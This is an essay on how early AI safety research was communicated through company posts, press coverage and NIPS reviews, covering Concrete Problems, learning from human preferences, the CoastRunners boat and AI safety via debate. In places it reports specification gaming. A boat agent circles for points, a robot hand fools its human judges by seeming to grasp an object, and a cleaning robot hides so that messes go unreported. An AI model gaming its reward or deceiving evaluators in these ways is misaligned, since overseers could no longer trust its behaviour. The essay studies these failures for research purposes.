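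None of this is in Google's post. Olah called the problems "long-term research questions" but did not indicate that the long term might include accidents on a much larger scale. OpenAI's post does not discuss superintelligence either, though the word "wireheading" and a mention of the Future of Humanity Institute are hints for people who already knew the field.

On June 22, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) supplied the missing statement in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, writing for the Future of Life Institute that the problems mattered for "both near-term and long-term AI safety", from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications. She also kept the paper's sorting of the problems by cause, which neither company had done, and named the difficulty of defining "low impact" as a key challenge. Her summary is about as short as Olah's and closer to the paper. She knew the paper well,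 since she was one of the nine people thanked for detailed feedback. She called it "a milestone" and had some stake in its success, since the institute, which she had co-founded, had paid for part of Christiano's work through a grant.

I would not call the companies' omission deceptive, because both posts sent readers to a free paper that sets out the larger concern.

Google's post, though, mentioned the researchers' rejection of speculation about dangerous machines but not their hope that their work would also help against the largest dangers.

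### What journalists took from the posts

Reporters covering "Safely Interruptible Agents" had mostly worked from an abstract full of technical terms. For "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Google and OpenAI each gave them a list of the five problems in plain English, and many reporters copied one. Their explanations of the problems were mostly accurate, and the mistakes tended to be in the headlines and jokes around them. The posts were only part of the reason, because the subject was also easier to explain than a proof about endless learning.

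eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) is built almost entirely from the posts. Its reporter quoted Olah on speculation and Christiano and Brockman on the problems not being new, and repeated that the issues were "relatively minor today". Digital Trends, which took its story from the news site Recode, also passed on Google's judgement that the problems were small for now. The paper's warning that small accidents were already a concrete threat had no such easy route into the news.

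The post a reporter relied on also affected who got the credit. Dice's *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety*, written for technology workers, followed OpenAI's order of the problems. It called the paper "the next OpenAI initiative" and presented Google Brain's researchers as colleagues, although Google Brain had led the work, as OpenAI's own post said. MIT Technology Review relied on Google's post and described the paper as Olah's, "coauthored with Google colleague Dario Amodei". Amodei is the paper's first author, but Olah had signed Google's post.

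Some writers read the paper itself. Boing Boing's *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* (2016) called it "excellent, eminently readable" and compared its problems to those in books on parenting and management. The Robot Report used an example that was in neither post, in which a robot must treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray phone. PC Magazine (2016) gave the paper's definition of an accident and explained that the aim this time was to avoid needing a kill switch.

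Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) joked about underground bunkers, then copied the list from Olah's post and quoted the paper on pets, soap and the loss of public trust that accidents could cause. Its writer concluded that the researchers worried mainly about sloppy design, not a robot revolution. The paper's next sentence after the one about trust concerns the risk of larger accidents, but Engadget left it out. The article kept the post's emphasis even though its writer had also drawn on the paper.

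The coverage still mentioned killer robots, usually to say that the paper was not about them. A headline in Wired began "Forget Doomsday AI". Gizmodo's writer, in *Google's AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov's*, pretended to be puzzled that the researchers had chosen a cleaning robot over "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us", and asked why Google was working on a kill switch if it did not fear AI. By comparing the paper's research questions with Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, Gizmodo presented them as rules. PhoneArena also called them rules in its headline, *Google announces 5 safety rules for its artificial intelligence development*, although the article reproduced the questions, misprinting "Reward Hacking" as "Reward Thinking".

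Deceit was the recurring theme of Popular Science's *Google Has A List Of The A.I. Behaviors*. The writer described robots that hide evidence of unfinished work and avoid humans to escape further assignments, and joked about two-hour lunch breaks. The behaviour comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where a robot rewarded for an absence of messes might hide from people so that they can't tell it about new ones. Such a robot avoids people because an unreported mess does not lower its score, not because it is lazy.

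Android Authority's headline, *Google outlines some key ways to keep an AI from taking over*, promised solutions to a problem that neither post had raised. But unlike most others, its writer noticed that Google had been careful to choose fairly harmless examples. The writer also raised Bostrom's "control problem" and the possibility of an "existential catastrophe", a concern that appears in the paper but not in Google's post.

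Readers who already worried about advanced AI did not necessarily mind the harmless examples. A member of LessWrong, a forum popular with such readers, reposted Google's text under the title *Concrete problems in AI safety*. One commenter liked that the failures did not resemble the *Terminator* films, because this might lead some people to "discuss them more seriously".

A company could also influence coverage through its press office. In a conversation transcribed on the site Coconote, a former reporter recalled that when he tried to interview Amodei in about 2015, Google's press office wanted him to read all of Amodei's research papers first. He later wrote a story about *Concrete Problems*.

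### Why Oren Etzioni approved

The most valuable press endorsement came from Etzioni of the Allen Institute. According to MIT Technology Review, he had criticised talk of AI's dangers as too vague for scientists and engineers to engage with productively. He now said that the new paper's scenarios were specific enough to allow real research, and told the magazine, "It's the right people asking the right questions." He also said it was still unclear whether the experiments would be of practical use.

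His approval counts for more than most of the early praise because he seems to have had no part in the work. He is not named in the acknowledgements, which do include Krakovna and Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder. Karnofsky recommended the paper that week and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and advisers of his organisation.

Google's post probably helped bring about the endorsement. MIT Technology Review published its report the same day, quoted Olah at length and took its examples of hidden stains and wet mops from him. The reporter then asked Etzioni, a known critic, for a response. Without the post, the magazine might have found the paper later or not at all. But this shows only that the post brought the paper to the attention of Etzioni or the reporter, not that it persuaded Etzioni.

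The reason he gave was about the paper's content: he wanted scenarios that scientists could investigate. The paper has many, each followed by suggested experiments, while the post has the scenarios without the experiments. He commented within about a day of the paper's release, so unless Google had shown it to him earlier, he may have read only part of its 29 pages, or only the post. His remark about experiments suggests that he knew something of the paper itself, but the magazine paraphrased that remark, so the wording may be the reporter's.

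"The right people" is a judgement about the authors, who built learning systems professionally, several of them at one of the world's most successful AI companies. Researchers at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had asked some of the same questions earlier without winning over critics of this kind. Their work was also more abstract and offered fewer experiments, so reputation may not be the only reason for the different reception. Nobody can know what Etzioni would have said about the same paper under MIRI's name, so the effects of reputation and content can't be separated.

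The authors themselves seem to have thought it mattered whose names were on the paper. The Anthropic founder who recalled consulting 20 colleagues described the paper as "almost a kind of political project", at a time when many people did not take safety seriously. The plan was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find authors at different institutions "who are credible". The founder was speaking years later and had an interest in the story, but the account fits the paper's cautious tone and the posts' emphasis on collaboration. Etzioni's praise of the people and the questions was close to the response the plan was meant to produce.

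Etzioni also had little to concede, because he was not against safety research as such. In his interview with Scientific American, he foresaw a need for "guardian" programs to keep other AI programs from becoming dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed practical problems with household examples, so he could welcome the research while still objecting to vague claims and talk of distant catastrophes. When he later published an essay on how to tell whether AI was about to destroy civilisation, the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* still described him as "a noted skeptic of AI risk".

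The paper's content and authors therefore probably did more than the post to win him over, and the post did more to make his opinion public. He gave the paper credibility as a research agenda. In the remarks the magazine printed, he did not assess its technical quality or novelty, which NIPS reviewers would have had to score. He also could not have vouched for results, since the paper had none. Even his approval of the questions looks generous beside the founder's later opinion that the paper "hasn't held up that well" as a list of problems, and that its value was as a "consensus-building exercise".

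## Learning from human preferences: one experiment, two posts and a conference review

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed the human effort needed for oversight as a research problem. A year later, in June 2017, two of its authors helped publish an experiment on it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots without showing them a score. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better one, and the program had to infer from these choices what they wanted. DeepMind and OpenAI each published a companion post while NIPS was still reviewing the paper, and the conference later made the reviews public. This lets us compare how the two labs and three anonymous reviewers described the same results.

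### From pairs of clips to a reward function

Christiano and colleagues begin with household tasks such as scrambling an egg. A programmer who wanted a robot to do this would need a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score, and a rough formula can lead to reward hacking. For some tasks, a person could demonstrate the right behaviour for the robot to copy. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot's body, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

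A reinforcement learning system may practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, too long for a person to judge every attempt. The researchers therefore trained a separate neural network, the reward predictor, to estimate what the person would like, and used its estimates as the agent's reward. Three processes run at the same time. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect as much predicted reward as possible. A person compares two clips of the agent's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks one, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell". The predictor trains on all the answers so far, except for the "can't tell" ones, and its revised rewards go back to the agent.

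Nobody tells the predictor how much reward any particular moment deserves. It has to find rewards that explain the person's choices. It assigns a reward to each moment of a clip and adds them up. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it gets closer to 1 as A's total rises further above B's. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them in pairs.

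Suppose the one-legged robot gets halfway through a flip in clip A and falls over in clip B. The figures here are invented, and each clip has only three moments. The predictor gives A rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which total 1.2, and gives B rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which total 0.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 is about 1.22, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 73 percent.

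The person then answers, and the system measures how wrong the prediction was with a quantity called the loss:

loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A) + μ(B) ln P(B)]

Here μ is 1 for the clip the person chose and 0 for the other, or one half for each if the person called a tie. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, which the predictor gave a 27 percent chance, the loss is 1.31, and for a tie it is 0.81. Training changes the predictor to reduce the loss over all the comparisons. If the person chose B, it pushes B's rewards up and A's down. If the totals moved to 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the predicted chance of A would drop to 60 percent and the loss for this comparison from 1.31 to 0.91.

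Only the difference between the totals affects the result, so the predictor could add the same amount to both and fit the choices equally well. The researchers therefore rescaled its rewards before passing them to the agent.

They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random a tenth of the time. In the example, this lowers the predicted chance of A only slightly, from 73 to 71 percent, but it matters much more when the predictor is nearly certain. If the totals differed by 10, the plain formula would give the less likely choice a chance of about one in 22,000, and a single mistaken click would produce a loss of 10. With the allowance, every choice has at least a 5 percent chance and the loss never exceeds 3, so a mistaken click distorts the predictor less.

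The researchers trained several predictors on different samples of the answers and asked people mainly about pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed, rather than pairs chosen at random. They call this method crude and report that it made the results worse on some tasks.

### Human judges and simulated judges

To test how well this worked, Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent during training and used afterwards to measure its performance. They also trained some agents in the usual way, on the real reward, and others on the answers of a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward.

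A simulated judge doesn't make mistakes from boredom or from misreading a clip, and it can make thousands of comparisons at almost no cost. Experiments with one show whether an agent can learn from comparisons at all, but not whether it can learn from comparisons made by people.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as simulated feedback to equally efficient, except on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, which did much better with human judges. The researchers had asked the judges to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the real reward. This surprised the researchers and later troubled one of the reviewers.

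The seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game mostly did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated comparisons, or slightly worse. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, an agent trained on human feedback failed to get past the first level, although agents trained on simulated feedback eventually did nearly as well as those trained in the ordinary way. The researchers suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points it can learn from, but human judges gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

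There is less evidence about human feedback than about simulated feedback, because each human result comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. Paid contractors who did not know the algorithm made most of the comparisons, but one of the researchers made them for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short.

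Christiano and colleagues then tried behaviours that had no reward function. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, in less than an hour of human time. Another robot, the Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. The researchers gave all the feedback for these behaviours themselves, yet in their introduction they present the backflip as something "a non-expert human" can teach. That may well be true, but the experiment did not test it.

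### Two posts, one day apart

DeepMind published its post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), on June 12, and OpenAI published *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) on June 13. Alex Ray, who co-wrote the OpenAI post, was not an author of the paper. Both posts begin with the danger of getting a goal slightly wrong, explain the training loop with a diagram and show the backflip. The backflip suited a post because readers could judge an animation of it as easily as the people who had trained it.

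DeepMind's post repeated the paper's weak claim about the backflip. Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, and listed backflips among the behaviours people could teach this way. OpenAI accurately described the trainer only as "a human evaluator".

In its post, OpenAI probably wrote "Breakout" where it meant the game Space Invaders. It wrote that its animations showed agents learning to "anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong", but the four animations are labelled Seaquest, Space Invaders, Pong and Enduro. If so, the post never showed a Breakout agent and doesn't contradict Leike and colleagues, who wrote that in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". The table compares the paper's results with both posts.

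| Game | Paper: simulated judge | Paper: human judges | In the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Matched or came close to training on the real score | Not singled out | Neither mentions it |
| Pong | Matched or came close | Not singled out | DeepMind: endless rally if feedback stops early. OpenAI: agent anticipates rewards |
| Seaquest | Came near, but learned more slowly | Not singled out | OpenAI: agent learns to value oxygen |
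| Qbert | Came near, but learned more slowly | Stuck on the first level | DeepMind: "failed to work at all" |
| Space Invaders | Never matched it, but often passed the first level | Not singled out | OpenAI: apparently shown, but not named |
| Breakout | Never matched it; scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons | Not singled out | DeepMind: "failed to work at all". OpenAI: agent anticipates rewards |
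| Enduro | Had difficulty learning | Beat one standard algorithm and equalled another | DeepMind: "superhuman". OpenAI: agent recovers from crashes |

DeepMind describes the Breakout result more harshly than the paper does. Christiano and colleagues report that the agent improved substantially but never caught up with one trained on the real score. Even if OpenAI's sentence did refer to Breakout, it claimed only that the agent's predictor could predict approval, which it might do while the agent played badly. DeepMind was more generous than the paper about other games. Leike and colleagues wrote that, apart from Enduro and the failures, the system performed comparably to standard training, which was not true of Space Invaders with simulated feedback. They also called the Enduro result superhuman, while the paper's discussion of it compares the agent only with other algorithms.

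The accounts also differ on how much of the agent's behaviour a person has to watch. Leike and colleagues put it at about 0.1 percent. Christiano and colleagues give the same figure in the abstract on the conference website, but the abstract printed in the paper says "less than 1%". OpenAI gave enough detail to work out the share for the backflip. Nine hundred pairs of clips, each clip one or two seconds long, make 30 to 60 minutes of video, and the robot had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The person therefore watched roughly 1 percent, about ten times the share DeepMind gave, in the post's main example.

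Both labs also showed readers a failure. In DeepMind's animation, a Pong agent hits the ball back and forth indefinitely instead of trying to win the point. Leike and colleagues explained that this happens when people stop giving feedback early in training. The agent then reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the predictor can overestimate their value. The paper reports the same experiment, in which agents trained only on comparisons collected at the start learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

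OpenAI's failure was more worrying. A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The human judges approved, and the predictor learned to reward the trick. Continued feedback can prevent the endless rally in Pong, but it would not have helped here, because judges who misread the image would have kept approving. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the image so that people could judge depth, and described this as a solution to "this particular problem".

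Leike and colleagues had written a day earlier that with this way of training "a human can spot and correct any undesired behaviours", and called that a crucial part of any safety system. The robot hand is a counterexample to that claim, and it came from their own collaborators. Christiano and colleagues did not report it in their paper, so the clearest evidence that an agent could learn to fool its judges appeared only on a company website, without peer review.

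OpenAI's post included another result that is not in the paper. Its researchers had spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The robot they trained with it did flip, but they thought the result was "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. They printed the formula, which multiplies the speed of the backward roll by a factor that depends mostly on height, so that anyone with OpenAI's free toolkit could repeat the attempt. The researchers made only one attempt and judged its elegance themselves, but most company posts of the period gave readers nothing they could run.

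OpenAI was again more exact about originality, the question that mattered most to the reviewers. In its post, it acknowledged that researchers had explored learning from human feedback before, linked to four earlier works, and claimed only to have scaled the approach up to harder tasks. Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution in the same way. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues mentioned no earlier work on the method and contrasted the system with "classic" reinforcement learning, so a reader could easily have thought that the two labs had invented the method.

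### What the reviewers asked for

The posts appeared in the middle of the review process. The NIPS (2017) timetable and the dates of the publications give this order:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 19 | Deadline for submissions to NIPS |
| June 12 | Preprint on arXiv; DeepMind's post |
| June 13 | OpenAI's post; first press report |
| July 24 to 30 | Authors may answer their reviewers |
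| September 4 | NIPS informs authors of its decisions |
| December 4 to 9 | Conference in Long Beach, California |

The public could read about the backflip twelve weeks before the researchers learned whether NIPS would accept the paper. Neither post mentions the conference.

NIPS published anonymous reviews of the papers it accepted. In the reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), only Reviewer 1 plainly recommended acceptance. Reviewer 1 praised the importance of the problem and the quality of the experiments, and predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community". Reviewer 2 wrote three sentences and dismissed the method as a trivial extension of earlier ones. Reviewer 3 found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound, but hesitated to accept it because it seemed incremental, and was "less enthusiastic" if it only added neural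 networks and harder tasks to a known method.

Their objection was fair by the conference's criteria, which included novelty. The researchers had written that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. They considered making it work on a much larger scale a contribution in itself, but two of the three reviewers were not convinced. The page does not include NIPS's reasons for accepting the paper anyway.

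Reviewer 1 also asked how closely the learned reward matched the real one. This matters because a reward predictor may be accurate only in situations its own agent has visited, and could then mislead a new agent that learns from it. The reviewer suspected that people judge a clip by how promising the situation looks rather than by the points scored in it, and asked whether the two clips in a pair began from the same situation.

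Reviewer 3 could not see how agents trained on simulated comparisons could outperform agents trained on the real reward, since the comparisons contain only part of the information in that reward. Christiano and colleagues had proposed that the predictor learns to reward whatever usually comes before success, which gives the agent useful hints earlier than the real reward would. Reviewer 3 was not satisfied and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

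In the published paper, the researchers added a footnote to the arXiv version's text, saying that clips almost never start from the same situation. They also added another citation of a 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues, which Reviewer 3 had named as too similar. Another addition says that the learned reward's surprising advantage over the real one may come from subtle changes in the scale of the rewards, or from a setting that keeps the agent's behaviour varied. This usefully weakens their claim, since the advantage may have little to do with learning from comparisons. But they ran no experiment to decide between the explanations, and did not measure how closely the learned reward matched the real one.

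These changes fit the reviewers' comments, but the connection is an inference because NIPS did not publish the manuscript the reviewers read, and the authors have revised the arXiv version several times.

The reviewers missed some problems. The published paper still credits non-experts with teaching the backflip. It describes the Atari experiments as using 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated comparisons, then reports results from 3,300, apparently because someone copied a sentence from the section on robots. None of the three reviewers objected that each human result rested on a single run. The published version also omits the pictures of the backflip, perhaps to save space, but the text still refers to them by a figure number that now belongs to a chart of Atari results.

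None of the three reviews mentions safety. The reviewers assessed the paper as reinforcement learning, which the paper encouraged by mentioning the risks of badly chosen goals only briefly, in its introduction. DeepMind and OpenAI presented the same work as safety research from the opening paragraphs of their blog posts. Acceptance by NIPS showed that a safety team could produce respectable machine learning, which had some value for a young field, but it did not mean the referees thought the method would make AI safer.

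### Could the reviewers know whose paper it was?

NIPS's *Author Guidelines* (2017) required authors to remove their names, affiliations and acknowledgements from a submission, but allowed them to put the same work on arXiv under their names. Reviewers would be asked not to search for such preprints, but could continue to review a paper if they already knew of its preprint. The guidelines don't mention company posts or press coverage.

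A reviewer who followed the rule about searching could still have come across this paper in the news. Probably few other submissions that summer featured a one-legged robot that learned backflips from 900 human judgments, so anyone who had seen either post would have recognised the manuscript at once. The preprint had already made the authors easy to identify, but the posts weakened the anonymity of the review by making it much more likely that a reviewer would identify the authors by accident.

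There is little sign that this helped the paper. Reviewers 2 and 3 were unimpressed, so if they knew the work came from OpenAI and DeepMind, they were not won over by it. Reviewer 1 predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention, which might reflect the coverage in June or just good judgment. Whoever made the final decision sided with the most favourable reviewer. But the area chairs who decided on papers the previous year knew the authors' names, and if the same was true in 2017, they could have been impressed by the names without seeing a company post.

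### A partnership as news

On June 13, the technology site The Register published *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, a report based on the preprint, OpenAI's post and a conversation with Amodei. The reporter compared the backflipping robot to "a bendy lamp post" and outlined the training loop correctly. He or she quoted OpenAI's warning that the algorithm is only as good as the human evaluator's intuition, and reported Amodei's view that the results were limited to very simple environments.

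Patel's article for the site Inverse, *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, made even more of the names. It opened with two of the biggest names in AI joining forces, and took from Wired an example of a boat-racing program that had exploited its score. Patel carefully described the paper as "currently unpublished" but available on arXiv. However, he misreported OpenAI's comparison of the two backflips, writing that conventional reinforcement learning took two hours to produce the awkward one. OpenAI's researchers had spent those two hours writing the reward function.

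The labs had encouraged reporters to focus on the partnership. Leike and colleagues introduced the paper as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI, and OpenAI announced that the two organisations planned to keep working together. A joint project by two famous competitors is also easier to explain than a method of fitting rewards to comparisons. The trade site AI Business reran The Register's text under the headline *OpenAI & DeepMind Team Up on AI Regulation*, although the research had nothing to do with regulation.

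Neither The Register nor Patel mentioned the endless rally in Pong or the robot hand that fooled its judges, even though the posts showed both failures in animations. These failures were the most informative part of the posts for anyone interested in safety, but they did not suit a story about two labs making AI safer.

The first reports could not have said that the paper had passed peer review, because NIPS had not yet decided whether to accept it. But Fortune (2017) was still using OpenAI's wording on December 12, three days after the conference closed. It described the algorithm with a phrase from the June post, as one that learns what people want "by being told which of two proposed behaviors is better."

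### From backflips to chatbots

Matthew Rahtz, a programmer working in his spare time, did the first detailed check by an outsider when he built the system himself, which he described in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He recommended OpenAI's "great blog post" to his readers before he mentioned the paper. The project took eight months instead of the three he had expected, and cost him about $850 in computing. A mistake in how his program scaled the rewards and images held him up for a couple of months because the predictor's accuracy looked fine throughout.

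In the end he could train a Pong agent that beat the computer every time, which is better evidence of soundness than either the posts or the reviews had provided. He also found that reinforcement learning was unstable. When he repeated a successful run on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings he had trusted worked only once in three attempts. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's human results, which came from single runs.

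People can compare almost anything, so the method also works without video clips. To train a language model, a program that writes text, people compare two answers to the same request. A predictor, now usually called a reward model, learns which answers people tend to prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The arithmetic is the same as for the one-legged robot, so answers with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 would again give a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

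Some of the same researchers later applied the method to text. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites a 2018 follow-up on Atari games and a 2020 paper on teaching a language model to write summaries. Amodei co-wrote both, and Christiano co-wrote the paper on summaries. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, call RLHF "a pivotal technique" for training language models such as ChatGPT. They date OpenAI's first RLHF paper to 2019, when the company applied the method to text, so their history apparently starts after the backflip experiment.

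Other engineers have since checked parts of this later work. The Hugging Face version of *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports learning curves that match OpenAI's 2019 results very closely. OpenAI's newer systems have been harder to reproduce. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) attributes this to small details in the code that can disrupt training, the difficulty of evaluating long answers such as hundreds of lines of code, and the time each attempt takes. It reproduces the earlier work on summaries instead.

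By 2026 the method had a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Lambert calls preference data "the engine" of this kind of training and considers it so rich that it is difficult to replace. Lambert can be expected to think well of the method, but engineers with no interest in AI safety also adopted it, because it made language models more useful. Their adoption of it gave the 2017 paper a kind of credibility that neither the posts nor the reviewers could have given it at the time.

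Nobody involved in 2017 seems to have foreseen how far the method would go. Neither post mentions training language models, although The Register's article included writing and technical support among the tasks it might one day help with. The reviewers who called the paper incremental were right that the basic idea was old, but they undervalued the demonstration that it could work with large neural networks. Later engineers turned out to need that demonstration.

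The weakness that OpenAI showed in its post persists despite commercial success. Lambert describes preference data as a proxy that engineers use because they cannot write down exactly what people want from an answer. A person comparing two answers can still prefer the one that only looks correct, just as OpenAI's judges approved of a robot hand that was not holding anything.

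## Posts published without a reviewed paper

The human-preferences paper eventually went through peer review, but OpenAI also used its website to present safety work that seems never to have been reviewed. A December 2016 post about a boat-racing game had no paper of its own. Two 2018 posts, on methods called debate and iterated amplification, came with papers that seem to have remained preprints.

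### The boat that did not finish

OpenAI published *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, on December 21, 2016. The post describes an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would also be racing well, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning programs.

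The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

Suppose, for illustration, that each target is worth 100 points. A boat that completes the course passes 30 targets in two minutes and earns 3,000 points. A boat that circles the lagoon every ten seconds hits 36 targets in the same time and earns 3,600. A program that learns only from the score will learn to circle the lagoon. This is reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Clark and Amodei referred readers to that paper for a longer discussion.

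Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment would have had to guess most of it. Clark and Amodei did not name the learning algorithm or give the training time, the number of training runs, the length of a game or any actual scores. They also did not describe the human players. If those players were trying to win the race, as most people would, their scores are a poor guide to how many points a person could collect when aiming for points. Clark and Amodei also made the stronger claim that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally. Beating the average human player does not establish this. It would require knowing the highest score a boat can get while finishing the course, which the post does not give.

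These gaps matter less for the main point. The researchers needed only one example to show that an agent can exploit a score in this way, and they had one on video. The post does not show how often this happens, or whether a different algorithm would have finished the race.

Clark and Amodei also suggested remedies: letting the agent imitate human players, having people judge its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it might infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. They did not test this, and the human-preferences experiment six months later used other games.

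### A blog post in the reference lists

Researchers soon cited the post as they would a paper. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed the worry that their own proposal, training an AI system to convince people, might amount to training it to deceive them. They replied that the problem was not unique to debate, since ordinary agents "can already learn to fool their reward functions", and cited the boat post as their source. The post does not fit this claim well, because the boat knocked over real targets and the game counted them correctly. The robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, described in OpenAI's post of June 2017, would have been better evidence.

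The preprint on iterated amplification also cites the boat post. Amodei was an author of the post and both preprints, so these citations show that OpenAI's safety researchers thought the example useful, but they don't add independent support.

People outside OpenAI also used the post. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, lists the boat race as Incident 65 and reproduces the post as a report of it. The entry reasonably classifies the behaviour as unintentional, but it wrongly gives the timing as "post-deployment". The agent was playing a game in a research benchmark, and nobody had deployed it. The words "in the wild" in the post's title may have caused the error.

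Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses the race as teaching material and lists the post as further reading. Its questions for students cover what the case implies for self-driving cars and robotics, and which methods could bring an AI system's behaviour into line with what people intend. The examples it gives are demonstrations and human feedback, two of the post's untested suggestions. Anthropic, which Amodei and Clark later co-founded, used the race to introduce its research on "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking.

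All of these use the race as an illustration, and it is a good one. But a student who reads about it in a textbook could easily assume it comes from a published experiment with a method section.

### AI safety via debate

The debate proposal addresses tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents, each trained to win, argue about a question in short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the researchers' example, an agent called Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and another, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The argument continues until it reaches a point the person can settle. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

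OpenAI's companion post *AI safety via debate* (May 3, 2018) includes the vacation example but omits the preprint's mathematical argument for why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. The judge can test a single number but can't count them all. Alice has to state the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. She then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 20 steps they disagree about one number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can in theory settle a very large class of problems this way, given perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes. They called the argument only an analogy, because they did not expect practical learning programs to solve every problem in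 that class.

Their experiment used handwritten digits in place of questions and pixels in place of arguments. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-black pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing three pixels each. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The liar could not misreport a pixel but could choose misleading ones. To pass off a 5 as a 6, it might reveal the curve at the bottom, and the honest player could respond with pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

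The post gives the result for six pixels when both players had to name their digits in advance. The preprint also gives results for four pixels and for a liar who does not have to commit to one digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

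A liar who does not have to commit to a digit wins if the judge picks any wrong one. This version is more comparable to the judge's unaided score, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases. When the liar has to commit, the judge compares only the two digits the players have named, though the researchers partly offset this by trying all nine possible lies on each image and giving the liar the win if any of them worked. Without commitment, debate improved accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels, about half the gain in the post. With four pixels and the honest player going first, accuracy rose only from 48.2 to 51.0 percent. The researchers had a reason to prefer the higher figure, since they want real debaters to state their answers at the start, but a reader of the post could not have known how much the gain depended on that rule.

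In the debate experiment, a search program chose the players' pixels, trying 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge. The players had not learned to debate, so the experiment estimates how well near-perfect players would do with this judge. It doesn't show that training would produce such players. It also doesn't show that they would be honest, because the researchers assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. Amodei and Irving introduced debate in the post as a technique that "trains agents" and did not mention the search, so many readers probably pictured two trained programs.

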